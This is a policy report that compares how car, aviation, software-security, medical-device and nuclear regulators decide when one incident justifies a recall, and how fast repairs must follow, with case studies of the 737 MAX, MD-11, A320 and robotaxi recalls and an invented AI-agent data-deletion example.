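To order a recall, the government must show that a defect exists and that it creates an unreasonable risk. Two rulings in 1977 made the risk easier to prove when a defect is dangerous. One concerned GM's Quadrajet carburettor, which could cause engine fires. GM argued that the risk was not unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit applied the "commonsense" approach of its 1975 ruling and concluded that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was too many for a part that was admittedly defective and clearly dangerous.

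The other ruling was the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, which concerned the pitman arm, a steering part whose failure can leave a driver without control. GM relied on a forecast of injuries over the cars' remaining life, and it won at trial. The appeals court's majority held that the government should have won without a trial. Judge Leventhal, who had written the 1975 opinion, agreed that GM's win should be overturned but wanted a new trial on whether the defect was a safety defect. The majority's approach makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a serious hazard is too rare to need correcting.

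These rulings excuse the government from proving many injuries, but not from proving a defect, so they do not make one bad accident enough for a recall. The 1988 court noted that the earlier steering case "abounded" with failed parts, and nobody disputed the defect in the carburettor case. If the cause is unknown, a manufacturer can still argue that one failure in a large fleet is not a significant number.

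### Software whose fault is known

That argument is no longer persuasive once engineers know the cause. In an enforcement bulletin on automated vehicles, NHTSA (2016) explained that it looks at the record of failures only when it does not know the cause. For software whose cause of failure is known, "a defect exists regardless of whether there have been any actual performance failures". The agency treats software and later updates as vehicle equipment, so a faulty update can be a defect in every car that received it. Manufacturers must keep looking for new risks even after a period of safe operation, and NHTSA expects them to contact its staff promptly if they find one.

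The bulletin is non-binding guidance. The two court rulings it cites for the point about known causes concerned wheels and carburettors, so applying that point to software is the agency's own reading. NHTSA would still have to show an unreasonable risk, but it regards some defects, including those that make a driver lose control, as safety defects no matter how few injuries they are likely to cause.

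The cause of a failure is easier to identify in conventional code than in a neural network. Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a man pushing a pram, and engineers find a line of code that discards slow objects near the kerb. Every car running that version has the defect, although only one has hit anyone. If a neural network misread the pram instead, engineers might be able to reproduce the mistake in simulation, at dusk and from a certain angle, without being able to explain why the network makes it. The bulletin does not settle whether knowing the conditions that reliably trigger a failure counts as knowing its cause. There is a good argument that it should, because those conditions let engineers predict which other cars will fail and when, which is the main use of knowing the cause. If it does not, the agency would have to go back to counting failures, and a manufacturer would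 have a stronger case against acting after the first.

### Software security: one confirmed attack

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have exploited. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that set up the catalogue, required federal civilian agencies to repair every flaw on it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for adding a flaw. The flaw must have an identifier in the public register of vulnerabilities, there must be "reliable evidence" that attackers have exploited it, and organisations must have a clear action to take.

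CISA sets no minimum number of attacks and does not require that anyone was harmed. Its guidance counts an attack on a honeypot, a decoy computer that security staff set up to attract intruders. The attacker gets nothing of value but has shown an intention to use the flaw. Working attack code published by a researcher does not count, even if it makes attacks easy, because nobody has yet used it in an attack. CISA looks for evidence of an attacker, and someone who has used a flaw once can use it again the same day.

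Outsiders can less easily tell what makes the evidence reliable. SecurityWeek found no public reports of attacks for some flaws on CISA's list, although CISA confirmed that attackers had used all of them. CISA can also list a flaw only after it learns of an attack. CIO Dive reports that after several late warnings in 2023 an expert called the catalogue "a trailing indicator" of hacking. In May 2026 CISA introduced a new form for organisations to nominate flaws (CISA, 2026).

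A dangerous flaw can be kept off CISA's list if agencies have no clear action to take. CISA added a flaw known as CVE-2022-26925, then removed it because the repairs would have broken certificate authentication, a way of verifying identity, at many federal agencies. Attackers used the flaw throughout, but CISA put it back on the list only once agencies could apply the repair without disrupting their own systems. CISA can still list a flaw that has no patch if the maker no longer supports the product, because it accepts removing the product from the network as the required action.

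One confirmed attack is still enough to put a flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws, but listing alone no longer determines how quickly agencies must act. Under a directive CISA issued in June 2026, the urgency also depends on whether the affected system is exposed to the public, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control it gives them.

### Lawsuits: an earlier accident as proof that the maker knew

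Regulators use incidents to prevent further harm, while courts in private lawsuits use them to decide who pays for past harm. In the 1975 case, GM asked the court to use the narrower definition of a defect from private lawsuits, under which the injured person would have to show that misuse had not caused the failure. The D.C. Circuit refused because Congress had written the car-safety law to prevent accidents and to supplement the ordinary law of negligence and product liability.

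In US product cases, an injured person can often use an earlier accident to show that the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger, which the law calls notice. The accident may also be evidence that the product was defective. Courts generally require the earlier accident to be "substantially similar", so that juries do not blame manufacturers for unrelated accidents. They consider whether the product was the same model or design and failed in the same way, and whether the circumstances were comparable.

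Federal courts differ on how similar earlier incidents must be to the one in dispute when the only issue is notice. In *Benedi v. McNeil* (1995), a case about liver failure in a man who took Tylenol and drank alcohol, the Fourth Circuit held that earlier incidents need only be similar enough to make the manufacturer aware of the danger. In *Cooper v. Firestone* (1991), a case about a truck wheel, the Ninth Circuit required substantial similarity for notice as well.

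Suppose the software company had done nothing, and on 20 March the agent deleted a clinic's patient records while merging a table with two address columns. The wholesaler's loss would be strong evidence against the company, because the same agent had made the same mistake on the same kind of table and the company had known about it since 9 March. If the agent had instead put a wrong dose into a summary for the clinic, the earlier deletion would be little evidence of a defect in the summaries, because the same model would have failed in a different way. The company could also argue that it had changed the system prompt between the two incidents, and the clinic would then need to show that the change did not affect the fault.

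A lawyer could also present the repair itself as an admission that the product was unsafe. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents this in federal courts. If a step taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the injured person cannot use it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may still admit evidence of the step for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the manufacturer disputes this. The rule exists so that manufacturers are not afraid to make repairs.

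The rule excludes only repairs made after the injury in question. A repair made on 9 March cannot help the wholesaler prove a defect, but a firm that suffers a loss on 20 March can cite it. Several federal appeals courts also allow evidence of repairs that a government ordered, because excluding it would not encourage voluntary repairs. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's supreme court held that the state's equivalent rule does not apply to claims of strict liability, where the injured person need not prove carelessness. In a strict liability suit there, a developer's quick repair may therefore be used as evidence of a defect.

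### The same deletion under each test

Applying the three regulatory tests to the invented case shows how much they differ, although none was written for an office agent. Suppose the agent had deleted a clinic's allergy records, so that a repeat could kill someone.

| Test | 9 March: one deletion, cause unknown | 30 March: trigger known |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation directive | Probably met, because the company cannot show that the risk is acceptable and all 400 firms run the same agent | Met |
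| US car recall | Doubtful, because one failure may not be a significant number | Probably met with no further failures, if the trigger counts as a known cause |
| Exploited-flaw catalogue | Not met, because nobody attacked the agent | Not met |
| Notice in a lawsuit | A later victim can use the deletion to show that the company had been warned | A later victim can also show that the company knew how to prevent a repeat |

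A single incident that justifies action across a fleet usually involves a plausible mechanism for a repeat, a design that other copies share and the potential for grave harm. A strong case on one of these can make up for a weaker case on another. Aviation authorities can act without fully understanding the cause if the result could be catastrophic. CISA can list a software flaw that has harmed nobody, because an attacker has already demonstrated the mechanism and every unpatched copy is open to the same attack. Copies of an AI model clearly share a design, so arguments about AI incidents will more often concern the mechanism and the severity of the harm.

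The tests conflict most clearly over a fault that someone has demonstrated but that has not yet caused an incident. NHTSA would call it a defect, while CISA would leave it off the catalogue until an attacker used it. The tests differ partly because CISA is choosing which of many known flaws busy agencies should repair first, while NHTSA is deciding whether a manufacturer must correct its product at all. An AI developer that finds a dangerous fault in its own testing is closer to the manufacturer's position.

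Regulators also treat deliberate misuse differently. For CISA, hostile use is the reason to act. Under car law, gross and unforeseeable abuse is a defence, although NHTSA warns that predictable abuse can amount to a defect. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards, could be either kind of abuse. The first person to discover one may be doing something the developer could not reasonably have expected. Once the prompt is circulating on a public forum, the developer can no longer plausibly call further misuse unforeseeable.

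Uncertainty about the cause of a failure has opposite effects in aviation and car law. An aircraft manufacturer that cannot explain a failure has trouble showing that its product is still safe, so it has a reason to investigate quickly. A car manufacturer with one unexplained failure can argue that one is too few to require action, but it loses that argument if it finds the cause. A test for AI incidents modelled on car law would therefore need a separate duty to investigate. Otherwise, the developer that learned least about its first incident would have the best case for leaving the component in service.

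## How aviation turns an estimated risk into a deadline

When an aviation authority finds an unsafe condition, it must decide how long the affected aircraft may keep flying before operators correct it. Grounding the fleet ends the risk at once, but it cancels flights and closes routes, sometimes for a fault that would cause one crash in many millions of flight hours. EASA and the FAA both publish methods for calculating an acceptable delay. EASA's method limits the extra risk that each aircraft may carry during the wait, with a separate cap for large fleets. The FAA's method also estimates the deaths expected across the whole fleet. The two methods can allow very different delays for the same fault.

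### How much extra risk one aircraft may carry

The European method comes from guidance GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, part of the agency's aircraft design rules. It starts from a target for large passenger aircraft of no more than one catastrophe per 10 million flight hours from faults in the aircraft itself. Fatal accidents from all causes, including operating mistakes, happen at about ten times that rate.

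A fault found in service raises an aircraft's risk until someone repairs it. If an aircraft spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk, its average lifetime risk would nearly double, which EASA thought might not be in the public interest. The agency preferred to limit the increase to about one third of the risk built into the design. Three quarters of the risk target then covers the design, and the remaining quarter is a reserve for faults found later. EASA expects about ten such faults in an aircraft's life, so it allots a tenth of the reserve to each.

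For an aircraft with a design life of 60,000 flight hours, the target amounts to 60,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or a 0.6% chance of catastrophe over its whole life. A quarter of that is 0.15%, and a tenth of the quarter is 0.015%, or 0.00015. This is the risk allowance for one fault, the extra chance of catastrophe that one aircraft may carry while it waits for the repair. Dividing it by the danger of the fault gives the time:

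hours allowed = 0.00015 ÷ chance of catastrophe per flight hour due to the fault

EASA's reaction-time table applies this formula. The calendar column assumes that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, and the last column is the product of the first two.

| Chance of catastrophe per flight hour | Average time to repair, in flight hours | In calendar time | Rate × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months | 0.00015 |
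| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 | 12 months | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months | 0.00015 |
| 2 in 10 million | 750 | 3 months | 0.00015 |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks | 0.00015 |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 3 weeks | 0.00015 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | Return to base | 0.00015 |

The last row shows only what the formula would give, because EASA does not let passengers fly at that level of risk. Fifteen hours at 1 in 100,000 would use no more of the aircraft's lifetime allowance than 15 months at the lowest rate, but the people on those flights would face a hundred times the target risk. EASA therefore ends its own table at 2 in a million per flight hour, or 20 times the target, where the formula gives 75 hours. Above that level, the aircraft must stop flying, except for specially authorised flights to bring it home empty.

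The allowance rests on some rough assumptions. EASA says "investigation has shown" a total of ten faults per aircraft but doesn't describe the investigation. If an aircraft type developed 20 serious faults and its operators used the full allowance each time, the faults would take up half the lifetime target instead of a quarter. The one-third figure is also a judgment about what the public would accept. The formula makes that judgment consistent, since two engineers with the same estimate of the danger will get the same number of hours.

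### From one aircraft to a fleet

For a fleet, the table gives the average time to repair an aircraft. If operators repair the fleet at a steady pace, the last aircraft waits twice as long as the average one, so an average of six months allows a final deadline of a year. The last aircraft also carries twice the average risk.

Engineers must also decide which aircraft to count, and EASA tells them to leave out any they know are safe. Suppose ten aircraft in a fleet of 100 have a part from a bad batch, and each of the ten has a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe per hour. If the airline knows which ten, the deadline for those aircraft is 150 hours. If it does not, EASA allows engineers to spread the risk over all 100, which lowers the rate to 1 in 10 million and extends the deadline to 1,500 hours. The ten bad aircraft would then run ten times the risk allowed for them. It is therefore worth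 finding out early which aircraft have the part, even though the formula by itself gives an airline more time if it does not know.

A large fleet can also have a high chance of a crash somewhere even if every aircraft is within its allowance. With 100 aircraft, the chance of at least one catastrophe during the repair period is about 1.5%. EASA caps the expected number of catastrophes at 0.1 for the whole affected fleet, which shortens the repair time for fleets of more than about 670 aircraft. At the ordinary allowance, a fleet of 6,000 would have 0.9 expected catastrophes, nine times the cap. Its operators would have about 170 hours to repair a fault with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, compared with 1,500 hours for a small fleet.

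EASA uses the same method for faults that could have hazardous effects short of catastrophe. The tolerable rates are higher, ending at 2 in 10,000 per hour, and the cap is 0.5 events for the affected fleet.

EASA calls the result the "theoretically maximum reaction time". Before calculating it, engineers should identify every measure that could lower the risk, such as inspections, crew drills and limits on routes. They then estimate the remaining risk, using "reasonably cautious assumptions", and compare the proposed schedule with the table. The agency does not want manufacturers to use the table to avoid a quicker repair if they could make one without high expense or disruption. The manufacturer's 30-day report should either include such a risk assessment to support continued flying or propose immediate measures until a better assessment is ready.

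### Why one study uses half the allowance

A presentation published by AEC, the Spanish quality association, gives an allowance of 0.000075 for the same rule. AEC assumes that an aircraft has a life of 30,000 flight hours instead of 60,000, which halves the lifetime risk and therefore the allowance. The other inputs are the same. At a risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour, an aircraft would have 750 hours for the repair instead of 1,500.

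The current figure is 0.00015, from 2012 guidance that was still in EASA's consolidated rules in August 2026. It is not a legal limit. EASA says its numbers are illustrations suited to large passenger aircraft, and that engineers should use them alongside their own judgment. An engineer working on an aircraft type with a design life of 30,000 hours would have good reason to use AEC's lower figure.

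The AEC presentation mainly addresses a different weakness in the method. Dividing the allowance by a rate assumes that the rate is constant, but parts that wear out fail more often as they age. AEC applies a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for failures that depend on age, to a piece of engine equipment. In its example, a part that has run for 400 hours is about 14 times as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for 100. A single average rate would give older aircraft too much time and newer ones too little. This matters less for software faults, because software does not wear out. The same division would work with agent sessions in place of flight hours.

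### The American method: one traveller and the whole fleet

The FAA assesses the risk from faults in large aircraft with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Before the agency adopted TARAM, engineers relied mostly on their own judgment, except for engine faults, according to the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, a draft policy statement that would replace the November 2011 policy. The FAA released the draft for public comment in March 2025, together with a new draft edition of the handbook that engineers use (MARPA, *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment*, 2025). The guideline values below come from the draft handbook, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*.

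Engineers using TARAM estimate two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the chance, per flight hour, that the fault kills a given person on board. The guideline is 1 in 10 million, similar to the European target. If some flights are riskier than others, engineers use the figure for the riskier ones.

Fleet risk is the total harm expected from a fault in all affected aircraft over their remaining service life if nobody orders a repair. For aircraft that carry 150 people or more, engineers count deaths, and the guideline is three. For smaller aircraft, they count "weighted events", where each crash counts as the fraction of people on board who are killed, and the guideline is 0.02. The two limits agree at 150 people, since 3 ÷ 150 is 0.02. Without the second measure, a fault in a 50-seat aircraft could reach three times as many expected crashes as one in a 150-seat aircraft before it reached the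 limit on deaths.

The formula for weighted events is a product of six factors:

fleet risk = failures per flight hour × hours per aircraft per day × number of aircraft × days × chance that a failure leads to a crash × share of people on board who die in such a crash

For deaths, engineers multiply this by the number of people on board. The handbook gives an invented example in which a capacitor in an entertainment control unit short-circuits, scorches its container and might start a fire that brings the aircraft down. The fleet has had nine short circuits in 8.64 million flight hours, or about one per million hours. One of them burned through its container. An engineer estimates that one burn-through in 20 would start an uncontrollable fire and that nine such fires in ten would end in a crash. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that a short circuit causes a crash. In such a crash, 68%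 of the people on board would die.

On average, 335 aircraft will each fly 2.1 hours a day for another 33 years. The fleet risk comes to 0.03 weighted events, which is above the guideline, so the FAA would probably order a repair. The individual risk is only 3.5 in a billion per hour, nearly 30 times below its guideline, but the fault could still kill people because hundreds of aircraft would fly with it for decades. The European formula would allow each aircraft about 29,000 hours, or 37 years at 2.1 hours a day, though the rate is too low to appear in the table.

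The individual guideline is useful in the opposite case. Suppose two old aircraft, a year from retirement, each have a 1 in a million chance per flight hour of a crash that kills everyone. If each flies 3,000 hours in that year, the fleet risk is 0.006 weighted events, well below 0.02, but each passenger would face ten times the risk set by the individual guideline.

To find a deadline, an engineer calculates how many days it would take the affected fleet to accumulate three expected deaths or 0.02 weighted events. The FAA compares this with the length of the control program, which includes the time to develop a repair, write the directive and comply with it. In the example, the manufacturer needs a year to prepare the repair kits while the FAA writes the rule. Operators then have two years to fit them, so the average aircraft waits two years from the start of the program. The fleet would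 accumulate 0.003 weighted events in that time, 15% of the limit.

The handbook's worksheet gives 400 days as the time available, but its own formula and inputs give about 4,800 days for the 562 aircraft then in service to reach 0.02. The example's conclusion still holds, because the proposed two-year wait is far shorter than 4,800 days. If the limit had really been 400 days, that schedule would have been much too slow.

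The FAA's calculation is stricter than a compliance time on its own because it also counts the time spent developing the repair and making the rule. If the manufacturer takes longer to design the repair, less of the allowance is left for operators. The FAA also calculates the fleet risk over the next 90 days to decide which faults its staff should deal with first.

To handle uncertainty, EASA asks for reasonably cautious assumptions, while the FAA tells its engineers to use best estimates and not to inflate them, because exaggerated risks could divert staff from more serious faults. When an input rests on judgment, the FAA recommends repeating the calculation with a high and a low value, but advises against setting every input to its worst value at once. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), which reviewed the earlier edition, found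 no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should account for uncertainty in the results. It recommended that the FAA update its policy within 18 months, but the draft appeared after that period.

Neither agency relies on the risk estimate alone. The FAA's draft policy describes the risk values as one of several factors, and the agency can issue a directive before anyone has calculated them.

### Emergency directives and interim actions

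An airworthiness directive normally goes through public consultation, which can take longer than a dangerous fault allows. Under EASA's internal procedure, *Continuing airworthiness of type design (CAP)* (2024), how much of the process the agency skips depends on how long it gives operators to take the first required action.

| First action due within | Usual procedure |
|---|---|
| 25 flight hours, 25 flight cycles or 30 days | Emergency directive |
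| More than that, up to 50 hours, 50 cycles or 60 days | Final directive without consultation, with comments afterwards |
| A longer period | Proposed directive, open to comment first |

An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year flies about 250 hours in 30 days. If every aircraft used the full period, the European formula would match those 250 hours to a rate of about 6 in 10 million per hour. When a directive sets its limit in hours or cycles, EASA bases its choice of procedure on the busiest aircraft or engines of the type, which reach the limit first. Its managers can depart from these thresholds, for instance when engineers have set the time by analysis without a numerical risk estimate.

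The shortest compliance time, "before further flight", grounds the aircraft until it is repaired. Passengers may notice only a delay if mechanics can finish in three hours, but the aircraft stays on the ground indefinitely if no approved repair exists.

Many urgent directives require only an interim action, such as repeated inspections, a limit on use or a new crew procedure, while the manufacturer develops the final fix. The risk allowance still applies to the remaining danger. EASA asks its staff to make every effort to define a final action that ends repeated inspections and limitations. EASA can also supervise a manufacturer's repair campaign without issuing a directive, but it must issue one if the unsafe condition persists.

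EASA does not extend compliance times for individual cases. The national authority where the aircraft is registered can grant a temporary exemption for urgent and unforeseen operational reasons. Otherwise, an operator that wants more time has to propose a measure that offsets the extra risk.

### The 737 MAX: an interim action that failed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. The aircraft had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

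The FAA issued an emergency directive nine days later, on 7 November. It gave operators three days to add a flight manual procedure for recognising unwanted nose-down movements and switching off the motor that caused them. The directive covered 246 aircraft worldwide, 45 of them on the US register, and did not name MCAS. The FAA called it an interim action. Boeing was working on a software change, and the FAA later said it expected to make that change compulsory by April 2019.

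In early December 2018 FAA engineers completed a TARAM analysis and estimated that without a software change the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. They assumed that the fleet would grow to some 4,800 aircraft and that 99 crews out of 100 would respond correctly to a false activation. A congressional committee made the estimate public a year later.

If everyone on board died each time, 15 crashes would amount to 750 times the draft handbook's fleet limit of 0.02 weighted events. The risk to a single aircraft looks much less alarming. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 60,000 hours, the fleet would fly 288 million hours, and 15 crashes would be about 5 per 100 million flight hours. That is half the European target, and EASA's table would allow about 12 months for the repair.

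The FAA's fleet method would have allowed less time. In the winter after the crash, the fleet had about 350 aircraft, which would fly about a million hours a year at 3,000 hours each. At the estimated rate, with 180 people on board each aircraft, the fleet would have reached three expected deaths in under four months. A software order in April, plus the time airlines needed to install the software, would have been too late to meet that limit.

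The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019, 132 days after the first. MCAS had again responded to a false sensor reading. At the rate implied by the FAA's estimate, the chance of another such crash in that time was only about 2%, so the estimate was probably far too low.

The service record already suggested a higher rate than the FAA's estimate. If the fleet grew evenly from the first MAX's entry into service in May 2017 to about 250 aircraft by the end of October 2018, it had flown roughly half a million hours when Lion Air 610 crashed. One crash in half a million hours is 2 in a million per hour, the level at which EASA's guidance calls for grounding. The 95% interval for a single event runs from about 5 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, so the FAA's estimate is at the bottom of that range. The analysts had a reason to estimate a lower rate than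 the raw record, since the new procedure was supposed to help crews, but the size of the improvement depended almost entirely on the figure of one failure in 100 crews.

That figure had little support from experience. By December 2018, two false activations were known to have occurred in service. On 28 October a Lion Air crew regained control with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and the next day another crew failed to regain control of the same aircraft. Because TARAM multiplies its factors, the estimate would have risen from 15 crashes to 150 if it had assumed that one crew in ten would fail. A sensitivity study on this input would have shown managers how much the estimate depended on it.

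Authorities reacted much faster to the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March. The FAA followed on 13 March, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. About 387 of the aircraft were in service worldwide. The FAA allowed the type to fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months later, once operators had installed new software and given pilots new training.

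Indonesia's accident investigators reported in October 2019 that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that the manuals did not describe it and that Boeing had misjudged how crews would respond. They also found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in September 2019 that Boeing had not properly considered how several alarms at once would affect a crew. In 2020 the House of Representatives' transport committee faulted the FAA for letting the MAX keep flying after its own analysis had predicted more crashes. Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, attributed the second crash to MCAS, but the NTSB objected that the report gave too little attention to the crew's actions.

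An interim action that depends on people therefore needs evidence that they can carry it out under realistic conditions. Testing ordinary crews in a flight simulator on the false activation, with all its alarms, could have provided some of that evidence within weeks.

### The MD-11 and the A320: two orders in one month

In November 2025 authorities issued two urgent orders, one for a small, ageing cargo fleet and one for the world's most widely used family of airliners. The table lists them alongside the orders on the MAX.

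| Order | Time from event to order | Required action | Time allowed | Affected aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX, 7 November 2018 | 9 days | New crew procedure | 3 days | 246 |
| 737 MAX, 13 March 2019 | 3 days | Stop flying | None | About 387 |
| MD-11, 8 November 2025 | 4 days | Inspect and correct by a method the FAA approves | Before further flight | 28 at FedEx and a similar number at UPS |
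| A320 family, 28 November 2025 | 29 days | Restore older software or replace a computer | Before next flight | About 6,000 |

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo aircraft lost its left engine and the pylon that held it to the wing while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. It crashed just beyond the airport, killing the three crew members and people on the ground. Boeing, which took over the type from McDonnell Douglas, recommended on 7 November that operators stop flying it. UPS and FedEx did so that day, which in effect grounded the fleet before the FAA's emergency directive made the suspension compulsory on 8 November. On 14 November the FAA extended the order to the DC-10 family, whose engine pylons have a similar design.

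The FAA grounded the aircraft within four days, before the cause was established or a failure rate could be estimated. It acted because an engine had come off in flight, other aircraft had the same mounting, and no crew procedure could make such a loss safe. The NTSB's preliminary report on 20 November described fatigue cracks in the parts that attached the pylon to the wing. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that Boeing had told operators in 2011 about four earlier failures of a bearing in the same mounting, on three aircraft. Boeing had judged at the time that such failures would not endanger a flight. A grounding order with no approved repair can last for months, and in January 2026 UPS announced that it had retired its MD-11s.

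The A320 order followed the JetBlue upset of 30 October, in which nobody died. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running the latest software. Most aircraft could go back to the earlier version within a few hours, though some older ones needed a replacement computer. Airlines worked through the weekend, and on 1 December, three days after the order, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 of some 6,000 aircraft still needed the work. EASA and the FAA kept the requirement in force in 2026.

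The size of the fleet helps explain the urgency. At 3,000 hours a year each, 6,000 aircraft fly about 49,000 hours a day. If the fault had carried the highest rate that EASA tolerates, 2 in a million per hour, the fleet would have reached its cap of 0.1 expected catastrophes in about a day. For a fleet the size of the MD-11's, the same cap would last for months, and the limit on each aircraft would be stricter.

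The actual danger was probably much lower. The aircraft kept flying for the 29 days between the upset and the order, and at a rate of 2 in a million per hour, about three of them would have crashed. But Airbus and EASA could set a short deadline without a precise estimate, because restoring the old software was cheap and quick. Under EASA's guidance, the calculated time is a maximum, and operators should make the repair sooner if they can do so without great expense or disruption. The MAX had no earlier version of MCAS that airlines could safely return to, so in November 2018 the FAA had to choose between grounding the fleet and relying on flight crews.

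## Fixed deadlines for cars, medical devices, reactors and software

Aviation authorities usually set a new deadline for each fault. Regulators of cars, medical devices and software mostly publish fixed periods in advance, and US nuclear plants have them in their operating licences. A fixed period needs no risk estimate, so nobody can delay its start by disputing one. However, most of these periods limit how long a company may take to report a fault or warn its customers. Only the reactor licences and a US order on software flaws set short, binding deadlines for the repair itself.

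The table gives the main deadlines as of December 2026. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States.

| Rule | What starts the period | Time allowed | What must happen by then | If the deadline passes | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars: report | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | Report to NHTSA | Fines of up to $27,874 per violation and about $139 million for a related series | No overall figure |
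| US cars: notice | The manufacturer files its report | 60 days | Letters to owners | The same fines | No overall figure |
| US cars: repair | An owner brings in the car once repairs are available | 60 days | Free repair | The law presumes unreasonable delay, which can mean a replacement or refund | About 65% of recalled cars repaired |
| Medical devices: report | The company starts a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days | Report to the FDA | Warning letter, seizure, injunction or fine | No overall figure |
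| Medical devices: serious cyber flaw (guidance only) | The company learns of the flaw | 30 days and 60 days | Warn customers by day 30, distribute a tested fix by day 60 | The company loses an exemption from the ten-day report | No overall figure |
| Medical devices: closing a recall (FDA's own goal) | The company tells the FDA that it has finished | 3 months | The FDA checks the work and closes the recall | None | 26% on time |
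| Reactors: one of two emergency generators fails | Staff discover the fault | 72 hours | Generator works again | The plant must shut down | No overall figure |
| Reactors: both generators fail | Staff discover the fault | 2 hours | One generator works again | The plant must shut down | No overall figure |
| US federal agencies: exploited software flaws | CISA lists the flaw | 3 or 14 days | Repair on every affected system | No fine | 26% of listed flaws fully repaired in 2025, among organisations that mostly had no legal deadline |
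| EU: exploited flaws in software and devices | The maker learns of an attack | 24 hours, 72 hours, and 14 days after a fix exists | Early warning, fuller notice, final report | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | Too recent to measure |

### Cars: quick reports and slow repairs

A US car recall usually starts when the manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect. The manufacturer must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days of that decision and write to owners within 60 days of the report. If no repair exists yet, it sends one letter about the danger and another when owners can book the work. Both deadlines are the same however dangerous the defect is.

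The five days start only when the manufacturer reaches that conclusion. For about a decade, some GM staff knew about an ignition switch that could cut engine power and disable the airbags, but GM did not begin a recall until February 2014. Its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims. NHTSA holds that a manufacturer cannot gain time by putting off the decision, and GM paid $35 million, the maximum penalty at the time, for reporting late.

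US law sets no general deadline for repairing all the cars in a recall. The manufacturer must repair each car within a reasonable time, and the law presumes that it has taken too long if a car is still faulty 60 days after the owner brought it in. The manufacturer may then have to replace the car or refund its price, less depreciation. A visit before the manufacturer's stated start date for repairs does not start the 60 days, so the presumption does not help an owner who is waiting for parts. If a delay risks death or serious injury, NHTSA can order a manufacturer to speed up the work by finding more suppliers or repair shops.

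NHTSA used this power in the recall of airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata. Heat and humidity gradually damage the propellant in these airbags, which can then explode in a crash and throw metal fragments at the driver. About 67 million airbags in the United States needed replacement, far more than manufacturers could supply at once. In November 2015 NHTSA took control of the schedule, and a year later it had sorted the cars into 12 priority groups by age, airbag position and local climate, so that the most dangerous cars got parts first. Manufacturers had to repair 15% of a group by the end of the first quarter after its launch and 100% by the end of the tenth.

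By the end of 2020, after five years of letters, phone calls and home visits, manufacturers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million recalled Takata airbags. The airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States. The repair schedule probably still saved lives by sending scarce parts to the most dangerous cars, but it could not make owners bring their cars in.

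When waiting for a repair is too dangerous, NHTSA or the manufacturer can advise owners not to drive. NHTSA did so in June 2016 for 313,000 older Honda and Acura cars, after tests suggested that as many as half of their airbags would rupture in a crash. No federal law stops owners from driving an unrepaired car, but a rental company with 35 or more cars must stop renting out a recalled car within 24 hours of receiving the notice, or within 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 of its cars.

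The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2011 that manufacturers repaired about 65% of recalled vehicles on average. Owners of older cars respond to recalls less often, partly because they have stopped using dealers and the manufacturer may not have their current address.

### Driving software that updates remotely

Remote updates remove the need to persuade owners to bring their cars in for repair. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it owns every car in its fleet and knows which software each one runs. The table shows most of Waymo's recalls and one by Cruise, a robotaxi company that GM stopped funding in December 2024.

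| Fault | First known event | Update | Recall report | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: car drove on after hitting a pedestrian | 2 October 2023 | Driverless fleet stopped on 26 October | 7 November 2023 | 950 |
| Waymo: cars hit a pickup truck on tow | 11 December 2023 | Complete by 12 January 2024 | February 2024 | 444 |
| Waymo: cars hit gates and chains | Inquiry opened 13 May 2024 | New release on 7 November 2024 | May 2025 | 1,212 |
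| Waymo: cars passed stopped school buses | 22 September 2025 | Complete by 17 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 |
| Waymo: cars entered flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | Interim update the same day | 1 May 2026 | 3,791 |
| Waymo: cars entered freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | From 16 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 3,871 |
| Waymo: car forgot a police officer's signal | 8 May 2026 | Complete by 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |
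| Waymo: cars entered closed freeway lanes | 1 October 2026 | Final fix pending; no freeway trips | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 |

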